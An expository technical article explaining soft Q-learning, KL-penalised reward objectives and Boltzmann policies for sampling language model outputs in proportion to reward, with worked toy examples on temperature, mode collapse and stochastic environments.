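# Soft Q-learning and energy-based policies for sampling language model outputs in proportion to reward

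## Sampling text in proportion to reward

Soft Q-learning is a technique from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from scores for its actions. It estimates how much reward each available action leads to in a given situation and turns these estimates into probabilities, so the program chooses good actions more often but still sometimes chooses mediocre ones. Ordinary Q-learning would always choose the action with the highest estimate. The technique suits language models well because they already assign probabilities to possible next words. In theory, the trained model produces each text with a probability proportional to the text's probability under the original model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. This target comes from an objective that developers already use widely to train language models on rewards.

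### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling program draws one and adds it to the text. *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in reinforcement learning terms. The *state* is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the *action* is the next token. The *policy* is the rule that assigns each action its probability, so a language model is a policy.

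When a language model emits a token, the next state is always the old text with that token added to the end, whereas a robot that tries to step forward may slip. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, call this a key difference from the usual reinforcement learning setting, because all the randomness comes from the policy. Anyone with access to the model can therefore compute the probability of a complete response y to a prompt x by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

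The reward, R(x,y), usually comes only at the end of the response, so every token before the last earns zero. A second model trained on human comparisons may score the finished response, or a program may check whether a maths answer is right or whether code passes its tests. If a calculation goes wrong in its second line, the low reward comes several hundred tokens later and doesn't show which line was wrong.

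### The objective and its maximiser

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why maximising average reward works badly for a language model. If one text scores highest, the best policy produces only that text. They call this distribution collapse, and they list earlier work that observed the symptoms (repetition, lost fluency, lost variety) in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward fixes this, because the collapsed policy is optimal for this objective.

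Right-or-wrong rewards cause a slightly different problem. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many policies then achieve the highest average reward. Average reward therefore can't distinguish a model that always repeats one correct answer from a model that gives only correct answers but keeps all the original model's variety among them.

The standard remedy adds a charge for moving away from the *reference model* π_ref, the model as it stood before reward training. Dymetman traces the idea to control theory of the mid-2000s. For each prompt the objective is

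J(π) = E_π[R(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The *temperature* β sets how strongly π is penalized for departing from π_ref. Because a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, the logarithm turns the penalty into a sum with one term per token. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes the penalty in this form. The penalty can therefore be assigned to individual tokens even when the reward cannot.

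This objective has an exact solution. Define the *reward-weighted distribution*

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where the *normalising constant* Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Now measure how far an arbitrary policy π lies from it. By the definition of the divergence,

KL(π‖π*) = E_π[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − R(x,y)/β + log Z(x)].

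The first two terms average to KL(π‖π_ref), and log Z(x) does not depend on y. Multiplying through by −β and rearranging gives

J(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique maximiser and β log Z(x) is the highest attainable score. Dymetman proves this assuming only that the reward has an upper bound and that the reference model gives every response nonzero probability.

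A toy example from Dymetman shows the trade-off between earning reward and staying close to the reference model. There are five possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. The first three are correct and have reward 1; the others have reward 0. At β = 1, Z is about 1.86, and π* raises the probability of a correct response from 0.50 to 0.73 while keeping the correct responses in their original proportions. The objective's value under π* is log Z, about 0.62. The unchanged reference model scores 0.50. A policy that produces only correct responses, in the same proportions, gets a reward of 1 minus a penalty of log 2, which leaves 0.31. These two policies fall short of log Z by about 0.12 and 0.31, which are exactly their divergences from π*.

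The identity also holds for models that cannot represent π*, which in practice means all of them, because a neural network with a fixed architecture can produce only some distributions over texts. Dymetman shows that among the policies a network can produce, the one with the highest objective also has the smallest KL(π‖π*), so maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to imitating the target distribution.

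### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, which describes how plausible each text is before accounting for reward. The factor exp(R/β) is the likelihood, and π* is the posterior.

Their derivation makes the reward-weighted distribution a literal Bayesian posterior. Suppose that rewards are never positive, so that exp(R) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. (If rewards have an upper bound, subtracting a constant from all of them achieves this without changing π*.) If R is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the reward-weighted distribution is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. Z is the probability that a text from the reference model is inoffensive. Training a network on the KL-penalised objective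 is then *variational inference*, which approximates a posterior by searching a restricted family of distributions for the member closest to it.

This separates choosing a target distribution, which Korbak and colleagues call modelling, from sampling from it, which they call inference. A dialogue system that must never curse needs a different target from one that should only curse less. For the first, they multiply the prior by 1 for clean texts and by 0 for the rest. A developer can then approximate either target by gradient training, by filtering the output of an unmodified model, or by soft Q-learning. A bad result can come from a badly chosen target or from a poor approximation to a good one, and the two problems need different fixes.

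The paper goes further and concludes that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, which is harder to accept as a general claim. It concedes in a footnote that in tasks such as translation, one may care only about the single best output. And if a reward captured everything its designers wanted, including variety, concentrating on the top-scoring texts would not be a defect. The case for staying near the reference model is strongest when, as is common, the reward is an imperfect proxy and the reference model contains information about good text that the reward lacks.

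The theory also does not fully describe actual training runs. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why average reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence from the reference model during training, and that it gives little help in choosing settings such as β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. At the same divergence, runs with the penalty gained more proxy reward but no more true reward. Dymetman notes that some recent work on long reasoning drops the penalty altogether. The posterior is the optimum of the objective, so a run that stops early or omits the penalty is not guaranteed to end near it.

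### Why the formula is not yet a sampler

The formula for π* gives the relative probability of any two finished responses without requiring Z, which cancels from the ratio. Computing absolute probabilities does require Z, which is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses of exactly 100 tokens. In *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) call the exact computation infeasible and find that estimates from a few samples can be highly unstable when β is small.

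Knowing Z would still not be enough. A language model writes from left to right, which requires the probability of the next token given an unfinished text, but the reward is undefined for unfinished text. After the words "The answer is", for example, sampling requires a measure of how much each candidate token raises or lowers the likely reward of the whole response.

One way around this is *rejection sampling*, which draws a complete response from the reference model and keeps it with probability exp((R − R_max)/β), where R_max is the highest possible reward. The kept responses follow π* exactly. Each one takes exp(R_max/β)/Z draws on average, which is about one and a half in the toy case and far more when good responses are rare. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that fewer than 1% of 500 attempts on each of its benchmarks obeyed the required formal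 grammar. At that rate, a user has to generate more than a hundred texts on average to get a valid one.

*Best-of-n* draws a fixed number of responses, n, and returns the one with the highest reward, so its output does not follow π*. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that its divergence from the reference model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 for a hundred draws. Because this bound grows so slowly, a large shift in behaviour takes an enormous n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a simplified case in which each symbol of a sequence adds its own reward. By the law of large numbers, nearly all long sequences then have close to the average reward per symbol, and beating that average by a fixed margin takes a number of draws that grows exponentially with length. Selecting symbol by symbol avoids this exponential growth,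 but it relies on knowing each symbol's reward as soon as the symbol is drawn, which is not possible with real language-model rewards.

### What policy-gradient training does

Current practice mostly does the extra computation once, in training, by changing the model so that its ordinary samples are better. Policy-gradient methods sample responses from the model under training, score them, and adjust the parameters so that tokens from better-than-expected responses become more probable and tokens from worse ones less probable. The *advantage* measures how much better than expected an outcome is. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) computes it using a second network, the critic, which predicts how well the current model will do from each unfinished text. PPO also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to change the model much based on one batch.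 Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two responses out of eight are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether or not it contributed to the outcome.

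With the KL penalty, both methods optimize the objective J above, so both are ways to approximate π*. Sampling is their main computational burden. Clavier and colleagues explain that each update should use fresh responses from the current version of the model, and that reusing old ones requires correction factors that make the updates noisy. Yang and colleagues find that PPO and GRPO dominate current training pipelines and that methods built on learned values remain largely unexplored for language models. This finding describes where researchers have put their effort and doesn't establish which approach is better.

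### What a value for unfinished texts must supply

The next-token probabilities of π* follow from its definition. Add up π* over all responses that begin with a state s, do the same for those that continue with token a, and divide. Z cancels, which leaves

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · E_ref[exp(R/β) | s, a] / E_ref[exp(R/β) | s].

Both expectations run over the ways in which the reference model might finish the text. So the missing quantity is a single number for each unfinished text, the *soft value*

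V(s) = β log E_ref[exp(R/β) | s].

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri et al., 2026) uses the same quantity, divided by β, to steer models accessible only through a paid interface.

In the toy case, suppose the first two responses begin with token A and the other three with token B. The reference model picks A with probability 0.32. Every completion of A is correct, so its soft value is 1. About 26% of the completions of B are correct, which gives a soft value of 0.37. Weighting the two tokens' reference probabilities by exp(V/β) raises the probability of A to 0.47, exactly the total that π* assigns to the first two responses. Using the average reward after B, 0.26, in place of the soft value would give the wrong probability, because π* depends on the average of the exponentiated reward, which gives more weight to good completions.

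Computing these values by brute force is infeasible at scale, because it would mean completing the text many times for each of tens of thousands of candidate tokens, then doing the same at the next step. Hwang and colleagues consider simulation to require too much computation even for their much shorter sequences of actions, so they train a network to predict the value. Soft Q-learning also learns its values, one for each possible next token, using a relation between the value of a state and the values of the states that can follow it.

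## The Boltzmann policy and the soft Bellman equation

The relation between neighbouring values comes from solving the KL-penalised objective one token at a time, starting at the end of the response, where there is no future value to estimate.

### Working backwards from the last token

Suppose a response needs only one more token. In state s, adding token a completes the text and earns the reward r(s,a). What remains of the objective is the average reward of this last token minus its share of the KL penalty:

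Σ_a π(a|s) [r(s,a) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))].

This has the same form as J, with single tokens in place of whole responses, so the same rearrangement works. The sum equals −β KL(π(·|s)‖π*(·|s)) + V(s), where the dot stands for the full list of next-token probabilities and

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β),
π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((r(s,a) − V(s))/β).

The divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy for choosing the last token, and V(s) is its score.

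Now go back one token. Token a earns r(s,a), which is usually zero this early, and leads to the longer text s'. From s' the best attainable score is V(s'), which the previous step has already worked out. The *soft Q-value* of a is therefore

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s').

Choosing the token now means maximising the same expression as before with Q(s,a) in the place of r(s,a), so the solution has the same form:

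V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β),
π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β).

Repeating the step leads back to the prompt. The equation for Q, with V computed from the Q-values of the next state, is the *soft Bellman equation*, and the rule for π* is the *Boltzmann policy*. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) makes this argument for reinforcement learning in general. In *PITA*, Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) write the equations for language models, keeping the reference model separate and setting V to zero once the text is complete.

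Q(s,a) includes the penalties for all later tokens but not the penalty for a itself. *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates* (Fox, Pakman and Tishby, 2015) explains that Q omits this penalty because Q describes what happens after a is chosen. The penalty appears in V, which equals the average of Q under π* minus β times the divergence of π*(·|s) from π_ref(·|s).

These equations agree with the soft value found earlier from conditional probabilities. Dividing V by β and exponentiating removes the logarithm:

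exp(V(s)/β) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β) exp(V(s')/β).

The right-hand side is a weighted average. If the only reward comes at the end, substituting the equation into itself until the text ends gives exp(V(s)/β) = E_ref[exp(R/β) | s]. The earlier formula requires many finished texts to estimate one value. The soft Bellman equation connects a text only to the texts one token longer, so a learning algorithm can check a prediction against its own predictions at the next step. Exact calculation is still infeasible, because it requires working backwards through every possible response, just as computing Z requires summing over all of them.

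### From token probabilities to the whole response

Each token probability contains a difference between two soft values, and over a complete response these differences cancel. Write the response as tokens a₁ to a_T, with s₁ as the prompt and s_{T+1} as the finished text. Substituting r + V(s') for Q in the Boltzmann policy and multiplying over all the tokens gives

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( Σ_t [r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)] / β ).

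Every intermediate soft value occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What survives is the total reward R(x,y), plus the value of the finished text, which is zero, minus the value of the prompt:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((R(x,y) − V(x))/β).

The probabilities of all responses must add up to one, so exp(V(x)/β) equals Z(x). Sampling one token at a time from the Boltzmann policy therefore draws whole responses from exactly the reward-weighted distribution, without search, rejection or lookahead during generation.

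The same algebra shows how errors in the Q-values affect sampling. Suppose a network's Q-values miss the soft Bellman equation by δ_t at step t, where δ_t = Q(s_t,a_t) − r(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1}). Then the cancellation leaves R(x,y) + Σδ_t in place of R(x,y), so the policy samples exactly as it should for a reward that includes the sum of the errors along the path. Small errors in the same direction add up. If each of 500 tokens has an error of 0.01β, the total is 5β, and the text becomes about 148 times as likely as it should be relative to a text with the same reward and no such errors. If the errors vary in sign, most of them cancel and the distortion is much smaller.

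### Values as energies

Physicists assign an energy to each possible state of a system, with low-energy states more probable. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, define an energy-based model in the same way, as a distribution proportional to exp(−energy). They call its normalising constant the partition function, and call the model "residual" if the exponential multiplies a base distribution. The Boltzmann policy is a residual energy-based model at every step, with π_ref as the base.

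The formula for the Boltzmann policy gives the energy of a token as −Q(s,a)/β and the logarithm of the normalising constant for that step as V(s)/β. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) identifies these terms for the case without a reference model. At the prompt, V(x)/β is log Z(x), so the normalising constant for the first token is also the constant for the whole response.

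Dai and Du note that energy-based models usually take a lot of computation to sample from, because nobody can compute the partition function. Haarnoja and colleagues faced this problem even within a single step, because their simulated robots chose from a continuous range of movements. They trained a second network to draw approximate samples. A language model has a finite vocabulary, and its final layer already sums over all tokens to turn scores into probabilities. The same operation computes the Boltzmann policy exactly. If the Q-values are correct, the soft values replace one sum over about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses with a hundred sums over 50,000 tokens each, so the remaining difficulty is learning the Q-values.

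Adding the same number to every Q-value at a state s changes V(s) by that number but does not change the policy, so many sets of Q-values give the same policy. Only one of these sets satisfies the soft Bellman equation, and for that set V(x) equals β log Z(x).

### An example with two tokens

Suppose the vocabulary contains only the letters a and b, and every response has two letters. The reference model gives each of the four strings a probability of 1/4, and β is 1. The exponentiated rewards exp(R) are 4 for aa, 4 for ab, 7 for ba and 1 for bb. Then Z is (4 + 4 + 7 + 1)/4 = 4, and the target probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.4375 and 0.0625.

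After a first letter a, the average of the exponentiated rewards is (4 + 4)/2 = 4. After b, it is (7 + 1)/2, also 4. Both first letters have the soft value ln 4, about 1.386, so the Boltzmann policy picks each with probability 0.5. If the first letter is b, the second is a with probability ½ × 7/4 = 0.875. The probability of ba is therefore 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.4375, as required.

Two more familiar ways of valuing the first letter rank a and b differently. By the best available reward, b is better, with ln 7 (about 1.946) against 1.386 for a. By the average reward, a is better, because half of the reference model's completions after b receive zero reward, which lowers b's average to 0.973. The soft value lies between the average and the best case, and here it is equal for the two letters because the chance of the best string after b exactly offsets the risk of the worst.

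| String | exp(R) | Target probability | Softmax over best-case values | Softmax over average rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 4 | 0.250 | 0.182 | 0.301 |
| ab | 4 | 0.250 | 0.182 | 0.301 |
| ba | 7 | 0.4375 | 0.557 | 0.348 |
| bb | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.080 | 0.050 |

The soft value of b rises towards the highest reward among its completions, 1.946, as β falls towards zero, and drops towards their average reward, 0.973, as β grows. The soft value of a is 1.386 at every β because both of its completions earn the same reward. The optimal policy therefore favours b as the first letter when β is below 1 and a when β is above 1.

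### Why a softmax over ordinary Q-values is a different sampler

Ordinary Q-learning defines the value of a state as the largest Q-value available in it. Programmers have long applied a softmax to these Q-values so that a learner tries different actions, a practice called *Boltzmann exploration*. Levine traces it to at least 1990. Boltzmann exploration is easy to confuse with the Boltzmann policy above because both choose actions with the same formula, but their Q-values come from different equations.

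In the two-token example, Boltzmann exploration picks b first with probability 7/11 and produces ba with probability 0.557. Its average reward is 1.588, slightly above the reward-weighted distribution's 1.544, but its divergence from the reference model is also higher, at 0.239 compared with 0.158. After the divergence penalty, it scores 1.349, below the optimum of 1.386. Someone who only wanted more reward might prefer Boltzmann exploration, though lowering β would be a more direct way to get it.

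The error grows when good endings are common after one token and rare after another. Suppose all ten possible second tokens give a correct answer after first token a, but only one of ten does after b. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the reference model is uniform. An ordinary Q-value is the best reward reachable after a token, so a and b both have value 1 and Boltzmann exploration picks each half the time. The reward-weighted distribution at β = 0.1 picks a about 91% of the time, because the soft value also depends on how likely the reference model is to reach a correct answer after each token.

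Haarnoja and colleagues describe the difference in terms of entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Boltzmann exploration spreads out the current choice, whereas the optimal policy also favours actions that lead to states where many later choices are good. Levine makes a similar point about *entropy regularization*, a common addition to policy-gradient training that rewards varied choices in the states the model visits but doesn't train it to reach states that allow more variety. To optimise the full objective, Levine recommends subtracting log π(a|s) from the reward at every step, so that this term at later steps counts towards earlier decisions.

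Using a softmax at the next step doesn't remove the problem by itself. The SARSA method replaces the best-case value of the next state with the value of the action that the current policy picks. Levine writes that this update optimises the entropy objective when combined with a Boltzmann policy. This seems to hold only if the update also includes the penalty for the next action. In the two-token example, the average reward after b under the Boltzmann policy is 0.875 × 1.946 = 1.703, which would still make b too likely as a first letter. Subtracting the penalty for the second letter, 0.316, restores the correct value of 1.386.

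### The entropy form

Haarnoja and colleagues use no reference model. Their objective adds α times the policy's entropy to the reward at every step, with α in the role of β. Their first theorem gives the optimal policy as exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α), with V(s) = α log ∫ exp(Q(s,a)/α) da. The integral replaces a sum because their actions are continuous. They prove in their second theorem that these values satisfy a soft Bellman equation, and in their third that applying the equation repeatedly from bounded guesses converges to the right values.

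Their tasks have no last step, so they start from an arbitrary policy instead of working backwards from the end. They compute its soft Q-values, form the Boltzmann policy from those values, and show that this new policy is at least as good in every state. Any policy that isn't already the Boltzmann policy of its own soft Q-values can therefore be improved, so an optimal policy must have the Boltzmann form.

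With a vocabulary of N tokens, the entropy objective equals the KL-penalised objective with a uniform reference model plus β log N per token, because the divergence from the uniform distribution is log N minus the entropy. The extra term does not affect the optimal policy if all responses have the same length. If lengths vary, it adds β log N to the objective for every additional token. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and β = 0.1, that is about 1.08 per token, which is more than the reward for a correct answer when rewards are 0 or 1. Without a limit or penalty on length, training a language model on this objective would strongly favour needlessly long responses.

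Bringing the reference model back removes that incentive. Yuan and colleagues divide the reward by β and add log π_ref(a|s) at each token. With this changed reward, the entropy objective equals the KL-penalised objective divided by β, so theorems about entropy also apply to language models. Their Q-value includes the reference model and equals Q(s,a)/β + log π_ref(a|s) in the notation used here. Levine uses the same change to the reward to justify assuming a uniform prior over actions.

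As β approaches zero, V approaches the largest Q-value, and the soft Bellman equation becomes the ordinary one. Keeping only the best token's term in the sum shows that V is at most β log(1/p) below the highest Q-value, where p is that token's reference probability. If p is one in a thousand, the gap is at most 6.9β. V therefore approaches the highest Q-value quickly when the reference model favours the best token, slowly when that token is rare, and never when its reference probability is zero. As β grows large, V approaches the average of Q under the reference model, and the policy approaches the reference model. Fox and colleagues describe the same limits in reverse because their β is the inverse of the temperature.

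### Only one set of values fits

Learning by repeated correction makes sense only if the soft Bellman equation has a single solution. Fox and colleagues proved that it does when the value of the next state is multiplied by a *discount* γ, a number below 1, so that future rewards count for less than immediate ones. Haarnoja and colleagues give the proof in a few lines.

If two sets of Q-values differ by at most ε for every state and action, their soft values also differ by at most ε. This is because adding ε to every entry of the second set makes it at least as large as the first everywhere and raises each of its soft values by exactly ε. The soft Bellman equation multiplies soft values by γ, so applying it to both sets leaves them at most γε apart, and applying it again leaves them at most γ²ε apart. Such a mapping is called a *contraction*. The equation can't have two different solutions,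 because applying it would leave both unchanged and yet bring them closer together.

Text generation normally uses no discount, and with γ = 1 the contraction argument guarantees only that the sets of values don't move apart. Repeated application of the equation still converges because responses have a length limit. The first application makes the Q-values for the last possible token correct, whatever the initial guess. The second makes those one token earlier correct, and so on, so a limit of T tokens requires at most T applications. A discount still helps in practice because it shrinks errors at every step. Without one, an error at the end of a long text can reach the prompt at full size.

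Adding a discount to text generation would change the target distribution. Each token would contribute γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) to the exponent, so the intermediate values would no longer cancel. The probability of a finished response would then depend on the value of every partial response leading to it, as well as on its reward. Levine interprets a discount as a chance of 1 − γ that the process stops after each action and earns nothing more. A discount of 0.99 would reduce a reward 500 tokens away to 0.7% of its size.

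### When the next state is random

Everything so far assumes that the chosen token determines the next state, which is no longer true when a language model talks to someone or uses tools. Yuan and colleagues point out that in a conversation, the state after the last token of a reply also contains the user's next message. A search engine or another program may also return results that the model can't predict. The probability of a whole conversation is then no longer the product of the model's token probabilities.

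Levine derives the soft values in a second way that shows what changes. Give every step an imaginary yes-or-no variable that comes out "yes" with probability exp(r(s,a)), assuming rewards are never positive, and condition on all of them being "yes". At β = 1, the soft value of a state is the logarithm of the probability that all remaining variables come out "yes". This extends the Bayesian reading of Korbak and colleagues from whole texts to single steps. For ordinary text generation it gives the same Q-values as maximising the objective. With random next states, conditioning gives

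Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β log E[exp(V(s')/β)],

while maximising the penalised reward gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')].

Both averages are over the possible next states, but the first gives far more weight to lucky outcomes. Conditioning on success changes the probabilities of the environment's responses as well as the model's choices, as though the agent could influence its luck by accepting a penalty. Levine corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and letting only the policy change, which gives the second equation.

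Suppose that in the two-token example the model writes only the first letter, and a fair coin picks the second. Reweighting the four strings by their rewards still gives ba a probability of 0.4375 and bb 0.0625, so a would have to follow b seven times out of eight. The coin picks a only half the time, however the model chooses the first letter. The correct Q-values are now the average rewards, 1.386 for a and 0.973 for b, and the best policy picks a with probability 0.60, for a penalised score of 1.201. Conditioning would still value both letters at 1.386 and pick each half the time, for a score of 1.180. Neither score reaches log Z, which is 1.386, because no policy can produce the reward-weighted distribution. The best policy produces the distribution of strings closest to it.

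The loss is small in that example but can be very large in others. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model picks each of two commands half the time. One always earns 0.5, and the other earns 1 in one run out of a hundred and 0 otherwise. Conditioning assigns the gamble a value of 0.54, higher than the certain 0.5, and the resulting policy picks it about 60% of the time. The correct value is the gamble's average reward, 0.01, and the best policy picks it less than 1% of the time. If failure earned −100 instead of 0, conditioning would still assign the gamble a value of 0.54, though its average reward would be about −99. Levine warns that policies of this kind can have disastrous outcomes.

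The problem disappears if the environment is deterministic. A calculator, or a fixed set of tests run on a fixed program, returns the same result every time, so the model's action determines the next state and the reward-weighted distribution remains attainable. If the environment is random, the soft Bellman equation holds on average over the possible next states, and generally no set of values satisfies it along each individual conversation. The choice of prompt is also random, but this is not a problem if each prompt has its own normalising constant. Conditioning on success across prompts would shift probability towards the easy ones.

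### Origins

The mathematics predates its use on language models by decades. Levine begins the history in 1960, when Rudolf Kalman showed that a method for estimating the state of a system from noisy measurements also solves certain control problems. In 2006 Emanuel Todorov described a class of decision problems in which the controller chooses the next state directly. Text generation fits closely, since choosing a token is the same as choosing the next text. Todorov called these problems *linearly solvable* because, in the exponentiated equation above, exp(V/β) is a weighted sum of its values in the next states, with no maximum to compute. Bert Kappen reached the same solution from problems in continuous time, using the mathematics of diffusion. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) treats Levine's tutorial as the clearest statement of the inference view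 and a continuation of Todorov's work.

Brian Ziebart worked on the opposite problem, inferring which rewards would explain observed behaviour. People rarely act perfectly, so a model that always picks the best action can't account for real data, whereas a Boltzmann policy gives every action some probability. According to Levine, Ziebart's *maximum causal entropy* method is equivalent to the corrected treatment of random next states, which holds the environment's probabilities fixed.

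Fox and colleagues introduced *G-learning* in 2015 to fix a flaw in ordinary Q-learning. Early in training, the value estimates are noisy, and the largest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Averaging over a prior policy reduces this bias, but too much averaging makes the estimates too low, because the prior also picks bad actions. An intermediate temperature must balance the two biases. Fox and colleagues therefore started with a strong penalty for leaving the prior and relaxed it steadily as data accumulated, ending near ordinary Q-learning. Their equation is the one derived here, with the prior as the reference model, except that it uses costs instead of rewards and includes a discount. In G-learning the penalty is a temporary aid to learning, but a developer who wants samples from the reward-weighted distribution has to keep β fixed at the value that defines the target.

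## How temperature and reward errors change what is sampled

An exact sampler is only as good as its target, and the target's shape depends heavily on β. For two responses to the same prompt, Z cancels, which leaves

π*(y₁|x)/π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂))/β).

The odds of sampling one response over another are their odds under the reference model times a factor that depends only on the reward difference and the temperature β. A reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 1.1 at β = 1, by 2.7 at β = 0.1, and by e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, at β = 0.002. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) calls β = 0.001 a common value, at which the same difference gives a factor of about 10⁴³.

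Two long texts can differ by a similar factor in their probability under the reference model. If each of 500 tokens is about 10% more probable in one text than in the other, the first text is about e^50 times as probable overall, which is enough to offset the reward difference. But the reference odds between kinds of answer, such as two solutions to a problem with all their possible wordings counted together, are rarely that large, so a small difference in reward usually determines which kind is sampled.

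### Equal rewards keep the reference odds

If two responses have the same reward, the exponential factor in their odds is 1. Two correct answers with reference odds of 100 to 1 therefore keep those odds at any β.

With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the target distribution multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, which raises a success rate of 1% to 99.6%. At β = 0.002 it is about 10²¹⁷, and the target is practically the reference model restricted to correct answers, so lowering β further has no visible effect.

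Suppose the reference model solves a problem by a common method 10% of the time and by a rare method 0.1% of the time. At β = 0.1, the target uses the common method in 99% of samples and the rare one in 1%. *SAGE* (2026) argues that this kind of training systematically neglects rare correct answers and suppresses them even when they earn reward. The formula supports a weaker criticism, which is that the target still uses the common method 100 times as often as the rare one. With right-or-wrong rewards, the target never lowers the probability of a correct answer, and here it raises the rare method's probability tenfold.

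### Whether the target preserves diversity

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that KL and entropy regularization "prevent mode collapse", where a model's outputs shrink to one or a few kinds. The proof correctly shows that the optimal policy gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference model does, but that probability can be too small for the action to appear in samples. At β = 0.002, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward 0.1 lower, it is sampled about once for every 5 × 10²¹ samples of the other.

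*TMPO* (2026), a paper on diffusion models, also starts from the fact that a Boltzmann target gives every outcome a positive probability. It favours minimizing KL(π*‖π), which becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any outcome that has positive probability under the target. If this divergence is below d, no outcome's probability is off by more than √(d/2). A divergence of 0.02 still allows an error of 0.1, so an outcome that should appear 10% of the time could almost never appear. If the target itself is concentrated on a few outcomes, a policy that matches it perfectly will be too.

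GX-Chen and colleagues use a more demanding standard, under which a distribution is multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability. The target often fails this test, either because β is small and the rewards differ slightly, or because the rewards are equal and the reference probabilities differ. When both differ, two responses are equally likely only if

R(y₂) − R(y₁) = β [log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂)].

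In one simulation, two good answers have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. According to the formula, they are equally likely at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policy's preference does switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. Each pair of good answers has its own balancing temperature, so tuning β can't in general make three or more equally likely.

Reversing the penalty to KL(π_ref‖π) doesn't solve the problem either. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal policy is then βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward. The weights are no longer exponential in the reward, but answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under π_ref.

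Adding an entropy bonus with weight η to the usual KL penalty with weight β flattens the reference model's odds between equally good answers. The target becomes proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) exp(R(y)/(β+η)). With η = β, odds of 100 to 1 become 10 to 1. The same exponent also makes all other unlikely text relatively more probable, including nonsense.

### Changing the target

If the target lacks variety, a developer can redesign it by changing the reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example where the reward is a log-density correction, positive for outputs to which the reference model assigns too little probability and negative for those to which it assigns too much. The KL-penalised optimum is then exactly the intended mixture. In general, a reward of β log(p(y)/π_ref(y)) makes any desired distribution p the target, provided that the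 reference model can produce every output that has nonzero probability under p.

GX-Chen and colleagues use this idea in Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). Among the sampled responses whose reward exceeds a threshold, MARA picks the one most probable under the reference model as an anchor, z. It then replaces the reward of every response y above the threshold with R(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)), which makes all of them equally likely under the new target. If one correct answer is 100 times as likely as another and β = 0.002, raising the rarer one's reward by only 0.009 makes them equally likely.

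Matching this target exactly is risky for text. If a checker tests only the final answer, a uniform distribution over all passing responses would consist mostly of strange texts, because strange texts that end correctly vastly outnumber fluent ones. Training may avoid this in practice because the model learns only from responses it samples.

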